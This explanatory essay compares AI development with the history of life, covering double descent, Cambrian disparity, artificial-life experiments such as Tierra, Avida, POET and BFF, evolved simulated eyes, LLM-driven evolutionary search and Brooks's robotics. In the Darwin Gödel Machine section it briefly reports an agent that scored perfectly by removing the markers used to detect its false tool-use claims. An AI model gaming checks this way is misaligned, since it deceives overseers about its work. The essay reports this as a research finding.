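*Bridging Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, a report posted on the forum LessWrong, matches stages of life's history with stages of deep learning. It compares early neural networks, which were good at narrow tasks, to single-celled organisms, and today's large models to Cambrian animals. Early multicellular life, which came between the two, had the burden of holding cells together and coordinating them before it gained much from being larger. The report compares this stage to double descent, a pattern in which models' error on examples they did not train on falls, rises and then falls again as the models grow.

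The peak comes near the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data perfectly. A smaller model can't fit all the noise in the data, so it mostly learns the broad pattern. At that size, roughly one setting of the weights fits all the data, including the noise, and its predictions tend to swing wildly between the training examples. A much larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training usually finds a smoother one.

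Linear regression is the simplest case of this. Suppose a model has p independent, normally distributed input features and uses the smallest weights that fit n training examples. Noise of variance σ² adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected test error if p is below n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1. With 100 examples, the added error is about σ² for 50 features, 10σ² for 90, 11σ² for 110, and 0.1σ² for 1,000. The first descent happens because extra features help the model capture more of the real pattern.

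But the horizontal axis of this curve is model size, so a researcher could train every model on it in the same week. Large language models also didn't pass through the peak as they reached their present abilities. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion word fragments. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion. Such models have too few weights to memorise all their data, and their loss has fallen fairly smoothly as developers enlarged them. According to the forum report, regularisation, which discourages extreme weights, may remove the peak even where it would otherwise occur.

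Falling error also does not imply greater variety, since a single design can improve. The forum report separately claims that AI architectures have suddenly diversified like Cambrian body plans, which is easier to check.

### What a real parallel would need

Palaeontologists can measure disparity by scoring species on a long list of features and averaging the differences between them. If d_ij is the share of features on which species i and j differ, the disparity of N species is D = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σd_ij, where the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose each pair of ten species differs in 40% of features, so D = 0.40. If one species then gives rise to 90 nearly identical species, diversity grows tenfold while D falls to about 0.07.

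Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known claim about Cambrian disparity in *Wonderful Life* (1989), his book about the Burgess Shale, a deposit of soft-bodied animals in British Columbia that is roughly 508 million years old. Charles Walcott, who discovered it in 1909, had assigned its animals to familiar groups. Decades later Harry Whittington and his students re-examined them and found creatures such as *Opabinia*, which had five eyes and a long, flexible snout. Gould concluded that Cambrian seas held a wider range of body plans than exists today, that extinction soon removed most of them, and that luck largely decided which survived. He argued that if we could replay the tape of life, different animals would probably survive.

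Many Cambrian fossils now seem less strange than they first did. Simon Conway Morris had reconstructed *Hallucigenia* upside down, walking on its stilt-like spines, and biologists now regard it as a relative of velvet worms. Many of the other odd fossils fit on early side branches of modern groups. *Morphological Disparity in the Cambrian* (Briggs, Fortey and Wills, 1992) compared Cambrian arthropods with living ones and found that the two groups varied in body form by about the same amount. Conway Morris later argued that convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar features, makes the outcome of evolution depend much less on luck.

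Later studies support part of Gould's pattern. Hughes, Gerber and Wills (*Clades reach highest morphological disparity early in their evolution*, 2013) studied 98 animal groups and found that early peaks in disparity were more common than late ones. Deline and colleagues (*Evolution of metazoan morphological disparity*, 2018) found, however, that several major groups, including arthropods and chordates, later expanded far beyond their Cambrian range. They attribute the wide gaps between living groups to the extinction of intermediate forms.

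Therefore, if AI models were diversifying in the same way, basic designs would multiply early, few new basic designs would appear later, and many early branches would die out.

### Many models, few body plans

The number of AI models has clearly grown. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Many are fine-tuned versions, which are existing models trained a little further for a particular purpose.

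There are far fewer basic designs than models. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. It alternates between attention, which lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions, and small networks that process each position separately. Developers have since changed how it represents word order, reduced the computation attention requires, and split the small networks into "experts" of which only a few run at a time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads from 2020 to 2025, reports a sevenfold increase in these mixture-of-experts models, which are still transformers.

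Before 2017, researchers mostly used recurrent networks for text and convolutional networks for images. Transformers then took over most language work and much of the work on images, protein structures and robot control. The range of designs in wide use therefore narrowed as the number of models grew rapidly. This resembles the later part of Gould's account, in which a few designs survive and then diversify, more than the Cambrian explosion itself.

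The number of body plans among AI models depends on what counts as a body plan. An image generator and a chatbot do very different things even if both contain transformers, so classifying models by function would show much more disparity than classifying them by architecture. Animals with the same body plan can also live very differently, as whales and hummingbirds do, though both are vertebrates. A closer biological match for today's models may be the cichlid fishes of Lake Victoria, which evolved into some 500 species in about 16,000 years, with varied diets and jaws but the same basic body.

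Gould's question about luck also applies to transformers. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that some research ideas win because they suit the available chips and software, and transformers suit chips that do many calculations at once. Gould could not rerun evolution, but AI researchers can partly test the role of luck by training other designs. Waleffe and colleagues trained several 8-billion-weight models on the same data for *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). One was a transformer, and another used Mamba, a design that compresses earlier text into a running summary of fixed size. The pure Mamba model did worse than the transformer on tasks that required copying from the prompt, but a hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. At that scale, at least, the pure transformer was not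 the only design that worked well, although attention remained useful.

### Why the family trees break

Laufer and colleagues studied AI models as if they were organisms. They linked each fine-tuned model to its parent and used descriptions and other metadata to measure how traits changed. Models in the same family resembled one another, as biological relatives do, but siblings tended to be more alike than parent and child.

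Random copying errors would make models resemble their parents more than their siblings. If a trait changes with probability m between parent and child, the two agree on it with probability 1 − m. Siblings agree if neither has changed, with probability (1 − m)², or if both have changed in the same way, with probability at most m². For m = 0.1, parent and child agree 90% of the time and siblings at most 82%. Siblings can agree more often than parent and child only on traits that change over half the time, and mostly in the same direction. People made such changes on purpose. Models drifted from supporting many languages towards English only, and from restrictive licences towards permissive ones, often in breach of the parent's licence. The data on these traits come from developers' descriptions of their models, so they are weak evidence of how the networks themselves changed.

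Copying complicates the tree in a different way. A perfect copy of a model isn't a new species, and a base model from 2023 can still gain children in 2026 alongside its distant descendants. Merging gives a model several parents. In the simplest version, a developer averages the weights of two models, θ = ½θ_A + ½θ_B, which usually works only if both were fine-tuned from the same base.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can transfer traits between model families. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, produced largely with its reasoning model R1, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. Those models inherited their weights from one lineage and much of their reasoning style from another. Bacteria often exchange genes across species, and related animals sometimes interbreed, but animals can't acquire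 major features such as a backbone from distant lineages.

Design ideas spread between AI models more easily than traits spread between animal lineages, which probably helps to explain why AI has so few basic designs, or "body plans". In animals, a useful trait generally stays in the lineage that evolved it, so lineages that separate tend to remain different. AI developers, by contrast, can copy a good idea from a published paper within months and can revive an abandoned design decades later.

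### A merger instead of an explosion

In *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) offers a rival to the Cambrian comparison. He suggests that AI is bringing about a change in human culture similar to the origin of the eukaryotic cell, from which animals, plants and fungi all descend. About two billion years ago, a bacterium began to live permanently inside another microbe, and its descendants became mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy. During the same long transition, a nucleus formed around the genetic material. In Rao's analogy, AI is the nucleus and humans are the mitochondria. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) also compares AI with earlier transitions in which separate organisms combined into larger wholes.

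Rao's comparison captures how closely AI is tied to people, which the Cambrian one misses. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, human institutions set their objectives, and people and AIs increasingly change one another's behaviour online. But mitochondria lost most of their genes and can't survive outside the cell, whereas people can still live without AI. At present, AI depends far more on people than the reverse. Rao offers the metaphor as a way to think about possible futures and doesn't claim that this one must happen. The biology is little help in forecasting it because, as Rao notes, the order of the original steps remains uncertain. If Rao is right, the Cambrian label is also premature, because eukaryotic cells existed for well over a billion years before the Cambrian.

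### Whether the label predicts anything

In *Biology don't care* (2026), a post on his blog Pharyngula, the biologist PZ Myers complains that AI advocates use the concepts of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". This criticism fits the double descent comparison, which treats model size as if it were evolutionary time. It is less fair to Laufer and colleagues, who used an evolutionary model to make a measurement and reported where it failed. Haseltine (2026) argues in *A New Form Of Life* that AI is alive by any working definition drawn from biology. Even if that is true, it wouldn't justify the Cambrian label, because life existed for about three billion years before the Cambrian explosion.

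"AI's Cambrian explosion" is a reasonable description of how quickly models and their uses have multiplied. As a forecast, it would imply that AI's basic designs will soon become fixed and that most of today's lineages will disappear for good. Either might happen, but the analogy gives little reason to expect it, because barriers separate animal lineages and extinction is permanent, whereas AI designers can borrow from any lineage or revive an old one. Kelly's forecast of many new kinds of minds rests on falling training costs and, like Pratt's forecast for robots, doesn't need the Cambrian analogy. Researchers could test Kelly's forecast by scoring new models each year on features such as how they store context, what they train on and whether their weights change during use. If cheaper training produces billions of personalised transformers, diversity will rise sharply while D stays low,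 but if Kelly's new kinds of minds arrive, D should rise as well.

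## Attempts to evolve complexity in software

Researchers have also tested the evolutionary analogy by running evolution on a computer. If natural selection produced minds without a designer, programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete might eventually do the same, and far faster. Many researchers have aimed for open-ended evolution, a process that keeps producing new and more complex forms. Their systems have evolved parasites, logic functions, eyes and record-breaking algorithms, but none has kept producing new kinds of complexity as life on Earth has.

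### Tierra and its parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to set off a digital Cambrian explosion. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he proposed to skip the origin of life by writing the first organism by hand, and then to create conditions in which diversity and complexity would grow without further help. His world, Tierra, was a simulated computer with memory for about 60,000 instructions. Its organisms were programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time.

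In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks a program, so Ray designed a language that tolerated changes better. It had only 32 instructions, and a program located a piece of code by searching nearby for a matching pattern instead of using a numerical address. The ancestor had 80 instructions. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved that much memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy as a new organism. When the memory was about 80% full, Tierra started deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that had made the most errors. The mutations were random bit flips.

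Parasites soon appeared. One flipped bit could make a program treat the middle of its code as the end, so that its offspring had only 45 instructions and no copying routine. Programs couldn't overwrite their neighbours, but they could run their neighbours' code, so the short programs reproduced by using a nearby full-length program's copying routine. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved a way round it. Hyperparasites also evolved. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's code, the hyperparasite took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself.

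Ray also found that parasites could preserve diversity. With mutation switched off, a community that began with 20 sizes of host had only 8 left after 30 million instructions. When Ray added the 45-instruction parasite to the same community, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. This fits several explanations of the Cambrian explosion, in which organisms diversify partly because of one another.

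The programs also became more efficient. The shortest self-copying program had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to reproduce, compared with 839 for the ancestor. But *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) reports that every run eventually reached a state where the only new variations made no difference to survival. Ray had described Tierra's evolution as open-ended, while admitting that it was "still falling far short of the Cambrian explosion". He had also defined life as self-replication plus open-ended evolution, and *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* points out that Tierra's programs don't meet the second condition.

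### Avida and the need for stepping stones

Avida, a related system from 1993, gives programs extra processor time for solving problems that the researchers choose. In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to study how programs evolve a complex ability, a logic function called EQU. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logical instruction in Avida's language was NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so a program needed at least five correctly connected NAND operations to perform EQU.

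Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but couldn't perform any logic function. In the main experiment the researchers rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions. The simplest ones doubled a program's energy supply, and EQU multiplied it by 32. In other experiments they removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, or for all eight.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
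|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The last group failed even though its populations produced more distinct genomes than those in the first group, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million. Their genomes were shorter and reproduced faster. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of the ancestor's length, and without rewards for simpler functions, selection had no intermediate steps to build on. No single simpler function was essential, since each of the eight was missing from at least one lineage just before it evolved EQU.

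Harmful mutations sometimes contributed to the evolution of EQU. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the mutation just before EQU appeared had disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on an immediately preceding mutation that was harmful when it arose.

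Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. This is a good answer if the aim is to test Darwin's account of complex organs, but it is less helpful to anyone who hopes to evolve general intelligence. As Taylor notes, the people who ran Avida built in the drive towards complexity by choosing which tasks to reward. Nobody has a comparable list of the simpler abilities that lead to general intelligence.

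### Evolving the problems along with the solutions

One response is to have the computer generate the stepping stones. Jeff Clune made the general case for this in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms. Clune described most AI research as a manual path, on which people discover the components of intelligence one by one and then have to fit them together. The alternative is to build an algorithm that searches for a general intelligence by itself. It would need to discover network architectures and learning algorithms, and generate environments in which to learn. Clune took biological evolution as proof that such a search can succeed, but expected researchers to find shortcuts, because copying the whole process would take far too much computation.

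In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2019) tried out the third part. POET's agents are two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world of stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground. Each landscape has its own agent, and the program repeats three operations. It alters existing landscapes to make new ones, keeping those that are unlike earlier ones and neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. It trains each agent on its own landscape. It also tries agents on one another's landscapes and replaces any agent that another outperforms.

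These transfers mattered. In one run, an agent on level ground got stuck with a mediocre gait, a crouching shuffle. Its copy in a landscape with stumps had to learn to stand up to get over them. When POET moved this upright walker back to level ground, the walker soon did better than the original. Agents usually failed on POET's hardest landscapes when they trained there from scratch, and also when the researchers steadily raised the difficulty towards that level. As in Avida, the useful intermediate steps did not always look like progress towards the final goal.

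*Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the first version had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation. The new version used small neural networks to draw the landscapes, which allowed far more varied terrain than the first version's few obstacle settings. The researchers counted how many landscapes were both new and eventually solved. With the original settings the count levelled off, but with the neural networks it was still rising when the run ended. Even so, every landscape was a strip of ground to walk across, so the agents could become better walkers but had no reason to acquire language or use tools.

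The most general AI systems since 2019 have come largely from what Clune called the manual approach. People designed the transformer and pretrained it on human-written text. This doesn't rule out the other approach. World models such as Genie 3 could give a successor to POET much richer environments, though it would still need a way to select the ones worth learning from.

### Replicators from random code

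Ray and the designers of Avida wrote the first organism themselves. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. The programs' language, BFF, has ten instructions for moving, changing and copying bytes and for repeating steps, and most other bytes do nothing. The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as a single program and split it in half again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, and the researchers set no goal.

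In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs arose and took over within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected the takeover by measuring how much of the soup's order came from repeated patterns. They took the entropy of the individual bytes, which is at most 8 bits per byte, and subtracted the compressed size of the whole soup, also in bits per byte. For random bytes, both numbers are close to 8, so the difference is close to zero. When copies of one program fill the soup, it compresses to a much smaller size but its individual bytes stay fairly varied, so the difference rises sharply. The researchers never saw a self-copying program arise in SUBLEQ, a very simple language in which the shortest hand-written replicator is much longer than in the languages where replicators did arise.

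The 2024 paper attributed the replicators mainly to programs modifying themselves and one another. Agüera y Arcas and Luca Versari, who co-wrote it, have since co-written a paper that challenges this view. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that detects a self-copying program as soon as it appears, before it spreads. They compared the usual soup with programs made by drawing bytes at random.

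| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Running and modifying one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart. Knierim and colleagues chose these mixtures knowing what a replicator needs, so the comparison isn't quite even, but it shows that in BFF a replicator can appear by luck, without gradual build-up. To spread through the soup, a replicator then had to interact with other programs. When the researchers blocked programs from assembling long pieces of code out of shorter copied pieces, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. This matters to Agüera y Arcas's broader view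 that life and intelligence grow by combining simpler parts, because in BFF combining seems to matter for the spread of replicators and not for their origin.

These experiments support the claim that selection can start without a designer, at least in a suitable programming language. They provide much less evidence about what happens afterwards. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw replicators change and compete for space, but nothing that resembled a nervous system.

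### Simulated animals that evolve eyes

A team from MIT, Lund University and other institutions has tried to evolve one organ, the eye, in detail. *What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, *Science Advances*, December 2025) describes simulated animals whose eyes evolve over generations while each animal learns to use the eyes it has. The team includes Dan-Eric Nilsson, who made the 1994 estimate of how fast an eye could evolve.

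Each animal is a small sphere with eyes around its middle and a neural network for a brain. Its genome is a list of settings in three groups:

- Morphological genes control the number of eyes, their position and their field of view.
- Optical genes control how each eye receives light, including the number of receptors, the width of the pupil, and the shape and refractive index of a layer that can become a lens.
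- Neural genes control the size of the network and how many earlier images it can use.

Together these settings allow about 10²⁰ designs. An outer process tried 16 animals per generation for 50 to 100 generations and used their scores to choose new settings. In an inner process, each animal learned its task from scratch by reinforcement learning in up to a million steps. Offspring inherited a design for eyes and a brain but nothing their parents had learned, which is closer to biology than most AI training is. However, the outer search was more directed than natural mutation because it kept track of which combinations of changes had worked.

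The researchers used three tasks. In navigation, the animal had to get through a maze quickly without touching the walls. In detection, it had to find a "food" sphere among very similar "poison" ones. Tracking was the same as detection except that the spheres moved. To see how the task shaped the eye, they started populations from an animal with one eye and one receptor. Only the number of receptors and the number and position of eyes could evolve.

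Animals evolved for navigation at first had many single-receptor eyes spread around the body, much like an insect's compound eye. From about generation 15, many evolved fewer eyes with more receptors in each, and most ended up with seven eyes with four receptors each. Tiwary and colleagues compare these to the unusual "eyelets" of Strepsiptera, a group of parasitic insects, rather than typical compound eyes. An earlier preprint, *What if Eye…?*, reported ten eyes and called them compound. Animals evolved for detection had two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each, similar to the camera-type eyes of vertebrates. They saw more detail than the navigators but lacked their wide field of view.

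Another experiment showed why a lens is useful. The researchers kept the eyes that had evolved for detection and let only the pupil change. It shrank almost to a pinhole, which sharpened the image but made it dark, because halving its radius cuts the light to a quarter. After 30 generations they let the lens layer change too. Performance dropped at first because the new lenses had random shapes. From about generation 50, focused lenses evolved, and the pupils could widen again without blurring the image.

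The team then varied the size of the brain and the sharpness of the eyes separately. Performance followed a power law in the number of network parameters, meaning that each doubling of the network changed performance by the same factor. The exponents were 0.69 for navigation, 0.74 for detection and 0.59 for tracking. But this held only if the eyes also became sharper. With blurry eyes, performance eventually stopped improving as the network grew. Detection needed sharper eyes than the other tasks. A longer memory could partly make up for a smaller network, especially in tracking.

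In *Why have so many different eyes evolved?*, O'Grady quotes Lauren Sumner-Rooney, an evolutionary biologist outside the team, as saying that the simulation "much more closely approximates how biology really works" than older models, which treated vision in isolation. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They set out to recreate the process of eye evolution, not its historical timeline. The simulated genes specify traits directly, whereas a real eye develops through the action of many genes, and the team left out much of the biology of receptors and neural circuits. They think navigation may have produced eyelets only because the simulation lacked some of the effects that make compound eyes successful in nature. Each simulated animal also had only one task, while real animals use their eyes for many.

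The team's website is titled *Artificial Cambrian Intelligence*, but the simulation has no evolving predators and prey, so it can't test the light switch hypothesis. Lund University's *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision* reports that the animals received no instructions. The researchers didn't specify what kind of eye the animals should grow, but they did write a scoring rule for each task. The experiment is good evidence that different tasks favour different eyes. It doesn't show that evolving eyes would lead to general intelligence, since the animals learned only what the scoring rules rewarded.

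### Language models as a source of mutations

In a newer kind of evolutionary search, a language model proposes the changes. Google DeepMind announced the best-known example, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. The user provides a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models read some of the best programs so far and suggest edits. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the edited programs and keeps a varied collection of good ones as parents for the next round.

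AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. On a set of over 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It sped up one operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%.

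Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues applied a similar method to AI agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues' system uses tests instead of proofs. A coding agent edits its own code, and the system runs the new version on a set of programming tests. It adds working versions to an archive, from which it picks the parents of later versions. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

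The language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from better tools for viewing and editing files, and from habits such as trying several solutions and choosing the best. Newer models have since scored far above 50% on SWE-bench, so the improvement with a fixed model is more interesting than the score. The archive helped because some of the best agents descended from versions that had scored worse than their parents. In a separate experiment meant to stop agents from making false claims about using tools, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims.

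Researchers have since made the source of mutations adaptable too. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep training the language model while it works on a problem, so that its suggestions improve. For one of Paul Erdős's problems, their method proved an upper bound of 0.380876, which is lower and therefore better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 and the best human result of 0.380927. *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, lets agents rewrite both the code that does their tasks and the procedure that generates their improvements.

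Evolution's share of the credit is less clear. DeepMind found that AlphaEvolve did worse when the language model always edited the original program instead of building on earlier improvements. But *Simple Baselines Are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that much simpler methods, such as asking a language model for many independent solutions, matched or beat elaborate evolutionary systems in three areas. For the mathematical problems, how people framed the problem and what knowledge they put in the prompt mattered more than the evolutionary procedure. Knierim and colleagues found something similar in BFF, where a well-chosen mixture of random bytes beat the supposedly creative process.

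Whether AlphaEvolve's search counts as evolution depends on the purpose of the comparison. The definition of natural selection does not require variation to be blind, and plant breeders who choose promising crosses are still directing evolution. If the purpose is to find ways to produce better software, AlphaEvolve is a fair example of an evolutionary method.

Evolution that uses a language model to propose changes is not evidence that intelligence can arise without intelligence, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of human work. Suppose an improvement requires a particular instruction in each of five places, and the language has 26 instructions, as Avida's does. Random changes to those places would succeed about once in 26⁵, or 12 million, attempts. A language model that recognises the kind of problem might succeed once in a thousand. It can therefore find improvements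 that would be out of reach for a blind search, so we can learn little from its success about how easily a blind search could do the same.

### Why the novelty runs out

The simplest explanation for the stalls is that the experiments have been too small. An Avida run in 2003 lasted about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. With 3,600 organisms, that is roughly 57 million births, fewer than the number of cells in a millilitre of dense bacterial culture. Taylor adds that most virtual worlds had held at most a few thousand organisms, while the median estimate of the smallest viable population for a wild species is about 5,000.

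Taylor doubts that size is the whole explanation, and points to limits in how people designed these worlds. Tierra's programs could exploit one another only in ways that their language allowed, mainly by reading and running a neighbour's code. In most systems, organisms couldn't evolve new senses or ways of acting. Their basic structure was also fixed, so nothing like the change from single cells to animals could happen. Most virtual environments were little more than empty space. Karl Sims evolved swimming and fighting creatures in the 1990s, and Taylor credits much of his success to a realistic simulation of physics, which let bodies interact in ways that nobody had specified in advance.

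*Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) proposes that five features, including a continuing drive to evolve, are necessary and sufficient for open-ended evolution. It also highlights robustness. Tierra and Avida prevent organisms from overwriting one another, so the organisms never have to maintain or repair themselves as living things do. This protection can't be the only obstacle to complexity, because BFF's programs lack it and still haven't evolved anything like the complexity of animals.

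Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who also co-wrote the POET paper, argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that fixed goals hinder discovery, because the stepping stones to a great discovery rarely resemble it and a search that rewards only resemblance to the goal discards them. The harmful mutations in Avida and the walker that learned to stand among stumps both support this. But Tierra had no explicit goal and stalled anyway, so removing the goal isn't enough.

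Researchers also disagree about what the experiments should try to match. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* observes that Tierra and Avida "ultimately peter out", whereas life on Earth shows a clear trend from the first replicators to mammals and birds. Yet *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* reports that, by several measures, the fossil record shows almost no growth in complexity after a large jump at the Cambrian explosion. If those measures are right, a digital Cambrian explosion that plateaus after a burst of new forms hasn't necessarily failed. But the measures leave out much that evolved later, such as flight and language, and no artificial system has produced anything comparable after its first burst.

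Experiments with larger populations could separate some of these explanations. Larger populations should keep producing new abilities for longer if small populations are the main problem, but should reach the same limits sooner if the main problem is the design of the world. The comparison between the two versions of POET supports the design explanation, at least in that case, because richer landscapes kept producing novelty after the original obstacles had stopped doing so. Language models remove one design limit, since they can write almost any program and suggest new tasks as well as solutions. Selection remains a problem, because AlphaEvolve improves only what its users know how to score.

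## Copying the order in which cognition evolved

Avida's programs evolved a complex function only when researchers also rewarded simpler ones, and nobody has a comparable list of steps towards general intelligence. The history of animal minds might suggest one. Several researchers have argued that AI should acquire its abilities in roughly the order our ancestors did, beginning with perception and movement and ending with language and abstract reasoning.

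### Brooks's argument from the timeline

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that many AI researchers in 1990 were doing things in the wrong order. Their programs reasoned with symbols that programmers had chosen. In one classic puzzle, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the programmer described its world in terms of boxes, bananas and which things were above which. Other people were supposed to work out later how a robot could get such a description from a camera.

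Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, based part of the case on how long the stages of evolution took. By Brooks's dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. About 84% of the history of life had passed before the first vertebrate, and humans had existed for only the last 0.07%. Brooks concluded that language, expert knowledge and reason must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". Brooks defined this essence as the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

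Brooks acknowledged that the same dates could support the opposite advice. Perhaps progress sped up because symbolic thought had evolved, in which case AI researchers can skip the slow early stages and start with symbols. Brooks replied that robots based on symbols performed worse than robots that connected sensing directly to action. That was a reasonable answer in 1990, but it relies on evidence about robots, so the timeline by itself doesn't favour either approach.

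Brooks's robots were impressive for their time. He built their control systems in layers, each of which linked sensors to movement. The bottom layer of a robot called Allen treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger for nearer objects, and moved it in the direction of the combined push. Another layer picked a new random direction about every ten seconds, and the top one looked for distant places to head for. Higher layers adjusted the signals of lower ones without replacing them, so Allen still avoided obstacles as it travelled. A later robot, Herbert, went into people's offices and took empty drink cans from their desks. Its arm began to search when the wheels stopped turning, without any signal from the rest of the robot that a can was within reach.

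In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks repeated the argument and advised researchers to build a complete working creature at every stage. He told a story about engineers from the 1890s who take a short ride on a modern airliner and go home to copy its seats and double-glazed windows. Brooks used the story to warn against starting with human-level intelligence, but people who copy evolution without knowing which features mattered could also make the engineers' mistake.

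The approach worked well for simple machines such as the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner released in 2002 by iRobot, which Brooks co-founded. But the approach did not lead to language or reasoning. Brooks stopped following the evolutionary order in 1993, when he moved from insect-like robots straight to Cog, a humanoid upper body.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

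Moravec's explanation was also evolutionary. Natural selection has refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain handle them without our noticing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we aren't very good at it. To match a person, a machine therefore has to be excellent at seeing but only mediocre at arithmetic.

One can accept Moravec's paradox, which is about how hard it is to match people at different tasks, and still reject Brooks's argument about the order in which to build abilities. Perception might be the hardest ability to match without being necessary for the others.

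### Bennett's five breakthroughs

Brooks gave only a rough sequence. In *Five Breakthroughs*, Bennett (2021) set out a detailed one for the human lineage, starting with the first bilaterians, animals with a left and a right side. Each breakthrough is a single new capability that accounts for many changes in the brain and has many uses. Bennett compares it to the arrival of electricity in the home, which explains the new cables, switches and circuit boards as well as the new lamps, heaters and telephones.

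| Breakthrough | Ancestors | What it adds | Some uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Early bilaterians | Sorting stimuli into good and bad, and turning towards or away from them | Finding food, escaping predators |
| Reinforcing | Early vertebrates | Learning from rewards what to do in each situation | Returning to remembered places, timing actions |
| Simulating | Early mammals | Trying out actions in imagination before taking them | Choosing a path, recalling past events |
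| Mentalising | Early primates | Modelling a mind, one's own or another's | Anticipating future needs, learning skills by watching |
| Speaking | Early humans | Communicating meaning in rhythmic sequences | Language, music |

An animal needs very little information about the world to steer. When a worm-like ancestor detected both food and dangerous heat, the two signals met in shared neurons, and the stronger one determined whether the animal moved forward or turned. Experience could change the strength of these signals, so an animal that felt pain in bright light would later be more strongly repelled by light.

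Reinforcing is what computer scientists call model-free reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward to expect from each situation s. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives reward r, it calculates an error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), and adds a fraction of δ to V(s). γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a fish values the entrance to a reef at 2, finds no food there, but swims on to a spot it values at 5. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so the fish values the entrance more. If expected food does not appear, the error is negative and the fish lowers its estimate. Bennett proposes that dopamine carried this error signal in early vertebrates.

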